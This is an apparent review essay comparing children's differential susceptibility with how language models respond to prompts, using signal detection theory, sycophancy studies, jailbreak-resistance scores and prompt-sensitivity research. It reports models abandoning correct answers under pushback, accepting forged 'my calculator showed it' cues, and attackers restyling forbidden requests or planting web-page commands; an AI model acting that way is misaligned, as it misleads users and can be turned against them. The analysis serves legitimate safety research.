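Twins also make it possible to estimate a genetic correlation, the extent to which the same genes influence two traits. Fraternal twins, unlike identical ones, share on average only half the genes that vary between people. If one twin's sensitivity to parents predicts the other twin's sensitivity to peers more strongly in identical pairs than in fraternal ones, shared genes are the likely reason. Here the genetic correlation was negative, meaning that adolescents whose genes made them more sensitive to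 their parents were less likely to have genes that made them sensitive to their peers. A single orchid trait would produce a positive correlation. The negative correlation is the strongest evidence for domain-specific sensitivity, although it depends on how well the markers capture sensitivity.

Markovitch, Hart and Knafo-Noam (2023), in *Environmental susceptibility for all*, used no markers. For 1,507 twins, also aged 11, they combined 18 measures of the children's relationships with parents, peers and their own twin with 10 outcomes, such as empathy, aggression and self-esteem. They placed each child in a mathematical space according to how that child's relationships and outcomes went together. The children were spread continuously over several dimensions. They did not form two clusters, as would be expected if there were two types of child, or lie roughly along a line, as would be expected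 if sensitivity were a single scale. Some were susceptible in many contexts and others in only a few. Comparing identical with fraternal twins suggested that genes contribute to these patterns, but no single temperament trait distinguished them. One weakness is that all the data came from the children and their mothers, so a cheerful child may have described both friends and self-esteem generously.

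Markovitch and colleagues also describe an analysis by Zhang, Widaman and Belsky, who gave younger children influence scores for 40 combinations of environment and outcome. Susceptibility to the family was only weakly correlated with susceptibility to childcare. The children's overall scores formed a bell curve, with no sign of separate orchid and dandelion groups. But adding up 40 noisy scores tends to produce a bell curve anyway, so this is evidence against distinct types only if the types would differ greatly in susceptibility.

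### Accepting and rejecting the same child

None of these studies observed the same child in both a good and a bad situation. Liu, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) did this with children aged 10 to 12 at a school in Hubei, China, in *Differential susceptibility to peer rejection and acceptance*. Of 455 children, 315 experienced both acceptance and rejection, and 140 received neutral feedback.

Each child made a profile on a website called "Get-to-Know-People", supposedly to meet pupils from another school, who were in fact fictitious. In one session, the child received six likes and no dislikes in three minutes and rose to the top of a ranking. In the other, the child received one like and five dislikes and sank to the bottom. The most popular pupil then sent a message saying whether he or she would want to be friends. The sessions were three weeks apart and in random order. To explain why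 the children had to repeat the task, an experimenter staged a phone call about a technical glitch that had mixed up everyone's feedback. The children rated their mood and self-esteem before and after each session, and learned the truth at the end of the second.

The researchers then used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of scores, and got three groups. The *Supplementary Tables* to the experiment list each group's average changes, given here in standard deviations of the ratings before feedback.

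| Change in | High reactivity (44.8%) | Mood reactivity (8.9%) | Low reactivity (46.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mood after rejection | −2.55 | −1.80 | −1.02 |
| Positive mood after acceptance | +0.66 | +0.69 | +0.47 |
| Positive self-esteem after rejection | −1.80 | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| Positive self-esteem after acceptance | +0.69 | +0.56 | +0.40 |

The high-reactivity children reacted more strongly than the low-reactivity children to both kinds of feedback. The small middle group also reacted more strongly than the low-reactivity children, but mainly in mood. No group reacted strongly to only rejection or only acceptance, whereas a half-and-half population like the one imagined earlier would contain both such groups. The result supports the theory's central assumption, at least for brief feelings about other children.

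The study is much better evidence about rejection than about acceptance. The high and low groups differed by 1.53 standard deviations in how far rejection lowered their positive mood, but by only 0.19 in how far acceptance raised it. Part of the reason is that the children already rated their positive mood at 4.14 out of 5 on average before acceptance, so it could rise by little more than one standard deviation. Their mood changes varied much more after rejection (variance 1.63) than after acceptance (0.10). Because the researchers estimated both reactions in one statistical model, a child's strong reaction to rejection may also have raised the estimate of that child's reaction to acceptance.

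A child who tends to use the ends of a rating scale would also look reactive in both sessions. A third session with the same children would have shown how much their ratings changed after neutral feedback, but only a separate control group received it.

The researchers had expected scores on a questionnaire about sensory processing sensitivity to identify the reactive children, but the scores made no significant difference to any of the 16 reactions they tested. The team's earlier experiment, *Are (pre)adolescents differentially susceptible to experimentally manipulated peer acceptance and rejection?* (2023), had found that more sensitive children reacted more strongly to both acceptance and rejection, but those children only imagined being accepted or rejected. Liu concludes in a dissertation, *Children's Differential Susceptibility to Peer Rejection and Acceptance* (2025), that the trait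 is at best a marker that works in some contexts.

Earlier within-child studies were about parenting, and their results were mixed. Liu and colleagues cite one that followed families for a year and found that 26% of adolescents did better when parenting improved and worse when it declined. The puppet experiment with younger children found no such group.

### What carries over to other responsive systems?

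In the Hubei experiment, the same children reacted to both acceptance and rejection, which came from the same source, took the same form and acted on the same feelings. Parents and peers are different sources, and among the twins, sensitivity to one did not reliably go with sensitivity to the other. Openness to a good influence may therefore predict openness to a bad one mainly when the two arrive in the same way and act on the same thing. This is only a guess, because the studies also differ in method and in the children's ages.

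Applied to language models, it suggests that a model which readily accepts a user's true correction will also tend to accept a false one from the same user on a similar question. It gives much less reason to expect that a model which makes good use of a textbook will also obey a command hidden on a web page or help with a forbidden request, so each pairing of a benefit with a danger needs to be tested separately.

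The studies of children can't settle how far a model could benefit from good prompting without being vulnerable to manipulation, because they measure how readily children change, not how well they tell good influences from bad. A child who feels hurt by five dislikes hasn't misjudged them. To test children's judgment, the experimenters would have had to mix genuine and fake feedback and see whether the children reacted only to the genuine kind. The bet-hedging argument doesn't apply to models either, because developers don't produce models the way parents have children.

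Models are also far easier to test than children, because a researcher can run the whole three-prompt test on a single model but can't raise the same child three times. Nothing carries over from one conversation with the model to the next unless the researcher gives it a memory.

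## Must a system that responds to context be open to manipulation?

A language model that abandons a correct answer may be too ready to change its answers, or it may be unable to tell a good reason from a bad one. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each problem.

Readiness to change is how little it takes to make a model alter its answer, whatever the quality of the reason. Discrimination is how well the model tells good reasons for changing from bad ones. Let a cue be anything in the prompt that favours a different answer, such as a textbook page or a user's guess. Suppose each cue has an apparent strength, and the model changes its answer when that strength passes a threshold c. The strengths of bad cues follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Good cues follow the same curve, shifted up by d. A low c means high readiness, and a high d means good discrimination.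 If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

share of good cues accepted = Φ(d − c)

share of bad cues accepted = Φ(−c)

| d | c | Good cues accepted | Bad cues accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 7% |
| 3 | 2 | 84% | 2% |

When d stays at 1, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 makes a model accept more good cues and more bad ones. If models differed only in their thresholds, those that accepted the most corrections would also accept the most false claims. But a model with d = 3 and c = 1.5 accepts more good cues and fewer bad ones than either model with d = 1. If models differed only in discrimination, and each had its threshold halfway between the two curves, the correlation between accepting good cues and accepting bad ones would be exactly −1. So the theory allows any relationship across models, depending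 on whether threshold or discrimination varies more.

### What a threshold can't fix

Bell curves never quite reach zero, so in this model only a system that never changes its answer is completely safe. The best threshold depends on how common bad cues are. Suppose they are nine times as common as good ones, and accepting a bad cue does as much harm as accepting a good one does good. The best threshold on average is then d/2 + (ln 9)/d. For a system that judges cues badly, with d = 1, this is 2.7, and the system ignores nearly all cues, accepting only 4% of the good ones. A system that judges well, with d = 3, has a best threshold of 2.2 and can still accept 78% of good cues while accepting 1% of bad ones.

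An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 52%.

Worse, an attacker can copy a cue that normally signals good evidence. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine open models wrong answers to arithmetic problems. All nine accepted a wrong answer more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed it" than when the user said only that they believed it, even though nothing in the prompt proved that there was a calculator. The median gap was about 18 percentage points.

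If a forged cue and a genuine one are word for word the same, a system that relies on the text alone can't follow the genuine one without also following the forged one. To avoid this trade-off, the system needs information from another source, perhaps by redoing the sum or by using a channel the attacker can't write to.

### Do real models fit this picture?

In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) tested ten models by suggesting the right option when a model had answered wrongly and a wrong option when it had answered correctly. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, accepted every suggestion, which is complete readiness with no discrimination. GPT-4o-mini accepted 32% of right suggestions and 4% of wrong ones, and Qwen3-4B accepted 71% and 25%. Solving the two equations gives these last two models almost the same discrimination, d (1.3 and 1.2), but very different thresholds, c (1.8 and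 0.7). GPT-4o did better than Qwen3-4B on both kinds of suggestion, accepting 80% of right ones and 8% of wrong ones, which gives a d of 2.2. These comparisons are rough because Qwen3-4B answered under stricter output rules than the two OpenAI models.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to a different decision, whether a situation calls for an action such as using a tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly equal accuracy on one test, but gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. Across 44 open models, discrimination generally rose with size within a family, but size did not determine the threshold. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had thresholds on opposite sides of neutral. The researchers could also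 shift a model's threshold by adjusting its internal signals, with no significant change in discrimination. Training on correct answers improved discrimination but also moved the threshold. If the same holds for accepting claims, a developer could make a model less willing to accept them without making it better at judging which ones to accept.

A model's threshold also depends on its prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) told models what share of a set of texts was written by AI, then had them judge whether texts from the set were. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the threshold by 1.19 on average, and discrimination by only 0.14. In this respect, models differ from children, whose temperament doesn't change with the instructions they are given.

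In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested whether a single readiness to change lies behind both giving in and accepting correction. Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions, challenged each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and recorded the models' internal signals before they replied. Lee then trained a simple classifier on the signals for wrong first answers, to predict which of those answers a model would correct. In all three models tested, the classifier also helped to predict which right answers the model would abandon, but only when Lee cut the replies short. When the models had room to finish reasoning, the classifier added nothing to what their confidence already predicted. Since the signals came from before the reply, the reasoning itself must have made the difference. The challenge contained no evidence, so the models improved at checking their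 own answers rather than at judging other people's reasons.

### Image classifiers that change too little

Research on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, comes closer to proving that a trade-off is unavoidable. Researchers had worried mainly about classifiers that change their answers too easily, because noise too faint for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that classifiers can also fail to change their answers when they should.

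Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that they could run backwards to turn its internal values into an image. They combined the values that determined its classification of one picture with all the other values from a second picture, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 categories. A standard network failed in the same way under a different attack. They partly attribute these failures to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for using enough information to identify the category but not for using the rest.

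*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) then showed that fixing one fault can worsen the other. A common defence trains the classifier to give the same answer to every image within a fixed distance of a training image, measured, for example, by the largest change in any pixel's brightness.

For a picture of a handwritten 3, the nearest image that people would read as another digit might be a 5 at distance 10. Pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning, so some images at distance 15 are still plainly 3s, perhaps the same 3 moved slightly sideways. A defence that keeps the classifier's answer the same for all changes up to 15 will get the shifted 3 right, but it will also make the classifier call the 5 a 3. Any radius small enough to exclude the 5 also excludes the shifted 3, which the classifier may then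 misread.

The argument assumes that the measure of distance sometimes puts an image closer to a different digit than to another picture of the same digit. A measure that never did so would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as recognising the digits, because anyone who had one could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

They also tested a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits as long as no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers made 100 altered digits within that limit and asked people to label them. The classifier's labels matched people's on 63% of these, and on only 12% of 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand. The guarantee was mathematically sound, but it also covered altered digits whose correct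 label had changed. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, though models trained to withstand large changes still did worse on the altered digits than a model with no defence.

### From pixels to sentences

The number of words that differ between two sentences is no better a guide to meaning than pixel distance. Adding "not" to "The patient is allergic to penicillin" changes one word and reverses the meaning, so a model trained to ignore every one-word change would miss the reversal. "Penicillin gives this patient an allergic reaction" changes most of the words in the original sentence but keeps its meaning.

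In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found this trade-off in BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A synonym attack replaces words with synonyms and succeeds if the model wrongly changes its answer. An antonym attack replaces words with antonyms and succeeds if the model wrongly keeps its answer. When BERT was trained to ignore synonym changes, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but that of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the synonym rate fell from 31% to 10% and the antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%.

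Training on both kinds of change lowered BERT's rates to about 26% for synonyms and 34% for antonyms, both below the rates with ordinary training. Much of the trade-off therefore came from training on only one kind of change, though the model trained on both resisted synonym swaps less well than the model trained only on synonyms. The antonym figures are somewhat unreliable because swapping in an antonym doesn't always change the right answer.

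In today's models too, a defence that reacts to the surface of a message will also reject good messages. A filter that deletes every page containing "ignore previous instructions" will delete articles about prompt injection, and a model rewarded for keeping its answer after every challenge will learn to ignore true corrections. Writing a perfect rule for which changes in the prompt should matter would be about as hard as solving the task itself.

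The proof doesn't apply to language models, because it concerns systems that must give the same answer to every input within a fixed distance of a given one. Developers rarely require this of a language model, and manipulation needn't be a small change to the input, since a jailbreak can run to several pages. The right response to a command also depends on who gave it. "Forward the inbox" is a legitimate request from the user but an attack when it comes from a web page. Reliable information about the source would therefore help a model distinguish legitimate requests from attacks where comparing the wording could not.

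### Selection by developers

Developers don't need to hedge their bets, as evolution led parents to do, because they can test a model under many conditions before releasing it and retrain it if conditions change. They have good reason to look for one model that judges well rather than keep a mixture of gullible and stubborn ones. Some variety may survive because customers want different things, not as a hedge against changing conditions.

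Developers' choices can still create a correlation between gain and loss. Suppose the two are unrelated among candidate models, both follow bell curves with the same spread, and companies release only the half with the highest gain minus loss. A model with a large loss is then released only if its gain is even larger. Among the released models, gain and loss would correlate at about 0.47, even though neither affects the other.

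Patching could instead hide a link between responsiveness and vulnerability that new attacks would expose. Developers train their models against known attacks, so a test made up of published attacks partly measures how recently a company updated its defences. The analogy with children also fails here because harsh parents, unlike attackers, don't search through thousands of phrasings for the most damaging one.

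Companies differ widely in how much they do to protect their models from attacks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) scored 41 models on resistance to jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral-Large scored 0.09, while models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 0.98 to 0.99. Even among the more capable models, scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.99.

### What else could create or hide a correlation?

Companies build many models by modifying earlier ones, so a sample of models can contain fewer independent observations than it appears to. If forty models come from six families, and models within a family behave almost identically, they provide little more information than six independent models would. With forty independent models, a correlation above 0.31 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but with six it has to exceed 0.81.

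Family names may not be enough to tell which models share errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, cite evidence that models from different providers give the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that, after accounting for capability, errors were about as strongly correlated between families as within them. *PhyloLM* (2024) identifies related models another way, by reconstructing family trees from the words they generate.

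General capability is a bigger problem, because it affects almost every test. Epoch AI, a research group, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and *Safetywashing* (2024) found that around half of AI safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. If gain and loss each correlated at −0.7 with capability and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.49. *Check My Work?* (2025) reports such a pattern. A student's correct hint raised the accuracy of the small GPT-4.1-nano by up to 14.7%, and a wrong hint lowered it by up to 15%, while the accuracy of the full-sized models generally changed much less in either case.

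Whether a model gains or loses from responding to context can also depend on how well it can already solve the problem. Kawada and Kellis found that a wrong answer close to the truth raised models' success rate from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems they almost never solved alone. The same kind of wrong answer cut the rate from 100% to 41% on problems they always solved alone.

The starting score matters even when the models behave identically. Lee gives the change in accuracy after a challenge as

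(share wrong at first × correction rate) − (share right at first × cave rate)

where the correction rate is the share of wrong answers put right and the cave rate is the share of right answers abandoned. With a correction rate of 40% and a cave rate of 10%, a model that starts at 70% accuracy gains 5 points and a model that starts at 90% loses 5. They break even at 80%.

The choice of models can reverse a correlation. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that scores on a maths test and a reasoning test correlated at −0.64 among 188 well-known models and at about 0.5 among 4,576. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations were still −0.63 and 0.32 after controlling for it.

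Whether to control for capability depends on the question. If more capable models also discriminate better, as Dong and colleagues found within model families, then holding capability fixed removes much of the variation in discrimination. It leaves the variation in thresholds, which produces the trade-off. A researcher who wants to know how much a model's readiness to respond to context adds to its vulnerability should therefore control for capability. A company choosing between finished products should use the uncontrolled figures.

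Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* points out that scores on different tests could rise together because one underlying ability drives them all, or because developers work on many separate abilities at once. If models that gain more from good prompting also lose more to manipulation, that correlation would be ambiguous in the same way.

Confidence in the first answer affects how strong a cue has to be. Kawada and Kellis describe the change in log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable one answer is than another:

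log-odds after the cue = w × log-odds before it + effect of the cue

An ideal reasoner has w = 1, but the nine models had values between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic, so they gave their first opinions too little weight. If the first answer is nine times as probable as the suggested one, the gap is 2.2. To overturn the answer, the cue must be worth more than 2.2 when w = 1, but only more than 0.9 when w = 0.4. Differences in confidence, which Shapira and colleagues raised as a possible explanation for their own comparison, can therefore make gain and loss rise together.

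Differences in a model's confidence can also look like an ability to tell good reasons from bad ones. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave in more often when their first answer was wrong, probably because they were less sure of it. Researchers usually offer corrections only after wrong answers and false claims only after right ones. A model that can't judge reasons at all, but has a threshold of 0 when its first answer is wrong and 1 when it is right, would therefore accept 50% of corrections and 16% of false claims, exactly like a model with d = 1 and c = 1. This effect may inflate the values of d for GPT-4o and the other models above. A fairer test would offer strong and weak reasons on questions where the model was equally confident.

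Floors and ceilings can create a correlation as well as hide one. Epoch AI uses an S-shaped logistic curve to model benchmark scores, and the curve flattens near 0 and 100. Suppose a helpful prompt raises every model's log-odds of answering correctly by 1, and a manipulative prompt lowers them by 1. All the models are then equally responsive, but they gain and lose different numbers of points depending on their starting scores.

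| Neutral score | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 6 |
| 50 | 23 | 23 |
| 90 | 6 | 13 |
| 99 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

Among the models that start at 50, 90 and 99, gain and loss correlate at 0.95. Between the models that start at 10 and 90, the one with the larger gain has the smaller loss. Measuring changes in log-odds removes the distortion in this example, but it doesn't work for scores of exactly 0 or 100, whose log-odds are infinite.

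Models that score high also give few wrong answers from which to measure a correction rate. In the experiment by Nee and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong first answer in only 78 of 1,665 runs, compared with 612 for Mistral 7B. The researchers asked each model every question three times, once for each wording of the suggestion, so Gemini's correction rate is based on about 26 questions, which are probably among the hardest in the set.

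## Is sensitivity to wording the same as responding well to a good prompt?

A model can look responsive because its answers change with every rewording, because it makes good use of help, or because it readily takes on a role. Researchers measure these separately. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output varies between prompts that mean the same thing. Gain is how much help improves the model's answers. Steerability is how far a legitimate instruction can move the model's behaviour in the requested direction, for instance towards the vocabulary of a six-year-old. Two imaginary models show how prompt sensitivity and gain can vary independently.

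| Model | Scores with three wordings of the same questions | Score with a textbook page added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50, 60, 70 | 62 | 2 |
| E | 60, 60, 60 | 80 | 20 |

Models D and E both average 60 without help. Rewording the questions moves D's score by up to 20 points, but the textbook page adds only 2. Rewording doesn't affect E's score, but the page raises it by 20 points. A study that varied only the wording would identify D as the responsive model.

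Using wording as a stand-in for prompt quality can also make responsiveness and vulnerability look linked when they aren't. If D's best-scoring wording counts as its good prompt and its worst-scoring wording as its bad one, D gains 10 and loses 10, while E gains and loses nothing. Across many such models, those that gained more would also lose more, even though the test contained no evidence, false claims or attacks.

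### Large swings from small changes

The best-known measurements of prompt sensitivity come from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which changed only the layout of prompts, such as the spacing, the capital letters and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". For each model it reported the spread, which is accuracy in the best format minus accuracy in the worst. Over more than 50 tasks the spread averaged about 10 percentage points, and for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, it reached 76. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, had a median spread of 6.4 points. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones were still sensitive to layout.

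A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, and Sclar and colleagues concluded that formats may not be good or bad in themselves. A colon that helps one model and hurts another is therefore not a good or bad environment in the sense differential susceptibility requires.

### How much of the variation is in the scoring?

Some of these swings came from how the answers were marked. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, putting each question into 12 templates that differed in wording and answer format. The usual scoring methods either compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed options or search its reply for an answer in a set form, so a correct reply in an unexpected form can count as wrong. Hua and colleagues instead had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

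Under the old scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, and the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a maths benchmark, however, rule-based scoring was already about as steady as the judge, because its software could recognise equivalent expressions.

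Another experiment held the models' knowledge constant. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on the same documents, giving some models the English text and others a Spanish translation. When they scored the smallest pair by the probability of each listed answer, the English model led by 5.3 points on an easier set of science questions. The lead disappeared when the models wrote out their own answers. Replacing only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase raised the English models' accuracy by roughly 8 to 14 points. Part of that rise occurred because the correct option had several phrasings to pick from, while each wrong option had only one. Their proposed scoring method avoids this by paraphrasing every option. They also found that the scores of open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters depended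 on how the answers were worded.

Using a model as a judge adds a difficulty, because the judge's instructions are also a prompt. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models the same judging tasks in five wordings. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was 0.89 when the same wording was repeated. Across different wordings, it averaged 0.47 for judgments of correctness and 0.69 for whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied, and was lower for vaguer qualities such as whether a dialogue was interesting.

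This weakens Hua and colleagues' argument less than it might seem to. They kept the judge's instructions the same for every template, apart from small adjustments for each benchmark. An erratic judge would add variation between templates rather than remove it. An overly lenient judge could hide variation, but human markers largely agreed with the judge's verdicts.

In the human marking, however, the model's answers to 27% of the questions were right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. Hua and colleagues treat the remaining 73% as evidence of stability, but average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, if the changes cancel out. A stable average therefore doesn't protect someone who asks a question only once from getting a wrong answer because of the wording.

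*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), focuses on these flips. In four models, the interaction between the template and the example accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual examples. A wording that helped with one example often hurt with another, and a single template was rarely the best or worst on every example.

Stronger models are sensitive to wording too. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested two leading models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, along with six open models. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the clean prompt to the worst alteration of each kind.

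| Model | Typos and broken words | Stray characters around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos hurt every model, but paraphrases barely hurt most of them. The exception is GPT-5, which ran with its reasoning set to the minimum. Romanou and colleagues note that the paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. Each prompt ran only once, so the result for the worst alteration reflects some bad luck as well as real sensitivity.

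Rigid scoring explains much of the largest swings in average accuracy, including the biggest one for Gemma 2. It doesn't explain why rewording a prompt can still change whether people mark an individual answer right or wrong. Attackers can exploit this remaining variation too, by restyling a forbidden request until a model complies.

### Why would a paraphrase change the answer?

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the cause inside the models. Each layer of a model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and the last one determines the probabilities of the next word. Take two prompts that mean the same, with hidden states h₀ and h₁. Let g be the gradient, which gives how fast the log-probability of a particular next word changes as the hidden state moves in each direction. Then, approximately,

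change in log-probability = g · (h₁ − h₀)

and the size of the change can't exceed the length of g times the distance between h₀ and h₁. If a model brought paraphrases close together, that ceiling would be low and the answers would have to be similar.

Liu and Chu trained an image classifier on ten kinds of picture and found that, through most of its layers, pictures of the same kind moved closer together. Language models instead moved paraphrases further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between paraphrases grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not fast enough to stop the ceiling from rising. Typos drove the hidden states further apart than paraphrases did, probably because a misspelt word breaks into unfamiliar fragments. This larger shift fits the heavy losses from typos in *Brittlebench*.

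The answers can be the same even if the ceiling is high. If g had length 0.1 and the distance were 70, the log-probability could change by as much as 7, but it wouldn't change if the two states differed only in ways irrelevant to that word. The approximation is also reliable only over short distances. Liu and Chu therefore tested the cause directly by forcing the two hidden states to match at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. Some decrease was to be expected because the later layers then had more similar input.

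The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice tests, Liu and Chu also measured the probability that the correct option came immediately next, which is close to the scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise. A template that leads the model to reply in a full sentence can lower that probability without changing the model's answer.

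Training can also separate sensitivity from competence. When Sadrieh trained models on several wordings of each instruction, 57% of the weights received conflicting signals, with at least one wording pushing the weight up and another pushing it down. Ordinary training averages these signals, so they partly cancel. When Sadrieh retrained all of a model's weights, two methods that resolved the conflicts nearly halved the variance on individual examples with little loss of accuracy. Simply adding more wordings to the training data raised accuracy the most but didn't reliably reduce the variance. So a developer can make a model steadier without much changing how well it performs its tasks, which would be hard to explain if sensitivity to wording and competence were the same trait.

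### How much does a better prompt help?

Rewording a prompt can improve a model's performance. Wahle's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, sorts paraphrases into types by the linguistic change they make and uses these types to rewrite instructions. Across 120 tasks and five models, the average gains were 6.4% in title generation, 6.3% in summarisation and 6.0% in text completion.

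The rewritten instructions mean the same as the originals, so these gains come from making use of prompt sensitivity. Part of such a gain can also be chance. If scores across wordings follow a bell curve, the best of 12 wordings will on average be 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the worst equally far below. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, where the judge's scores have a standard deviation of half a point, that is less than one point each way. Less careful scoring could make the difference large enough to be mistaken for the result of good prompt engineering.

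The results of Romanou and colleagues also suggest how popular prompting tricks affect more recent models. They report both the range from best to worst and the drop to the worst alteration, and subtracting the drop from the range gives the gain from the best. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 gained nothing from added personas, emotional phrases or explanations. Llama 3.1 70B gained 2.1 points from the best additions and lost 5.3 from the worst, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 1.8 and lost 14.8.

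Across all eight models, these gains and losses correlate at about 0.75, but this is weak evidence for the hypothesis. The correlation depends entirely on two closely related Llama models, since the other six gained essentially nothing. In addition, none of the added text was meant to mislead, and the stronger models may not have gained because their scores were already near the maximum.

Besides rewording a question, a good prompt can add information, as the correct hints did in *Check My Work?*. A test of the hypothesis needs prompts that add helpful information, because the corresponding danger is a wrong hint rather than awkward wording.

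### Steering a model's opinions

Steerability can be measured on questions with no right answer, because it is how far a prompt moves a model's replies in a chosen direction. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) generated 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and translated them from English into seven other languages. A judge model rated each reply from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). The researchers then told the models to be a "staunch defender" of either individual rights or government authority. The steerability score is the difference between the average ratings under the two instructions, so it can be at most 4.

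The average score in English was 3.10, higher than in the other two languages, Romanian and Chinese. Google's Gemma 3 27B was the most steerable. Its average rating was 2.27 with no instruction and close to 5 when told to defend government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 was the least steerable, reaching only 2.4 under the same instruction. It also reversed the usual pattern by being least steerable in English. Samway and colleagues suggest that its safety training may work less well in other languages. If steerability changes with the language of the prompt, it isn't a fixed property of a model.

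Translation alone could also shift the answers. With no steering instruction, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and a more authoritarian 4.6 in Hindi. If the translations are faithful, that 1.8-point difference is prompt sensitivity, measured on the same scale as steerability.

A high steerability score is good or bad depending on who gives the instruction and why. A novelist and a propagandist may both need the same convincing speech for an authoritarian minister. The test therefore can't show whether Sonnet 4's low score reflects poor steerability or good resistance to manipulation.

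Other researchers have varied steerability within one model. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, computed a model's scores for each possible next word twice, once with a custom system prompt (the standing instructions) and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then exaggerated the difference:

final score = custom score + α × (custom score − default score)

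With α at 0 the model behaves as usual, and a higher α strengthens the custom prompt's effect. When told to imitate a weak student, Qwen 2.5 14B still got 91% of maths problems right at α = 0, but only 11% at α = 2.

The same team told five models to stick to one subject, such as medicine, then asked them on-topic questions and off-topic questions written to get around the restriction. Each cell below shows the share of questions the model accepted at α = 0 and then at α = 2.

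| Model | Suitable questions | Adversarial off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53% → 25% | 65% → 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89% → 75% | 55% → 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 90% → 73% | 82% → 57% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 80% → 61% | 86% → 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% → 44% | 99% → 70% |

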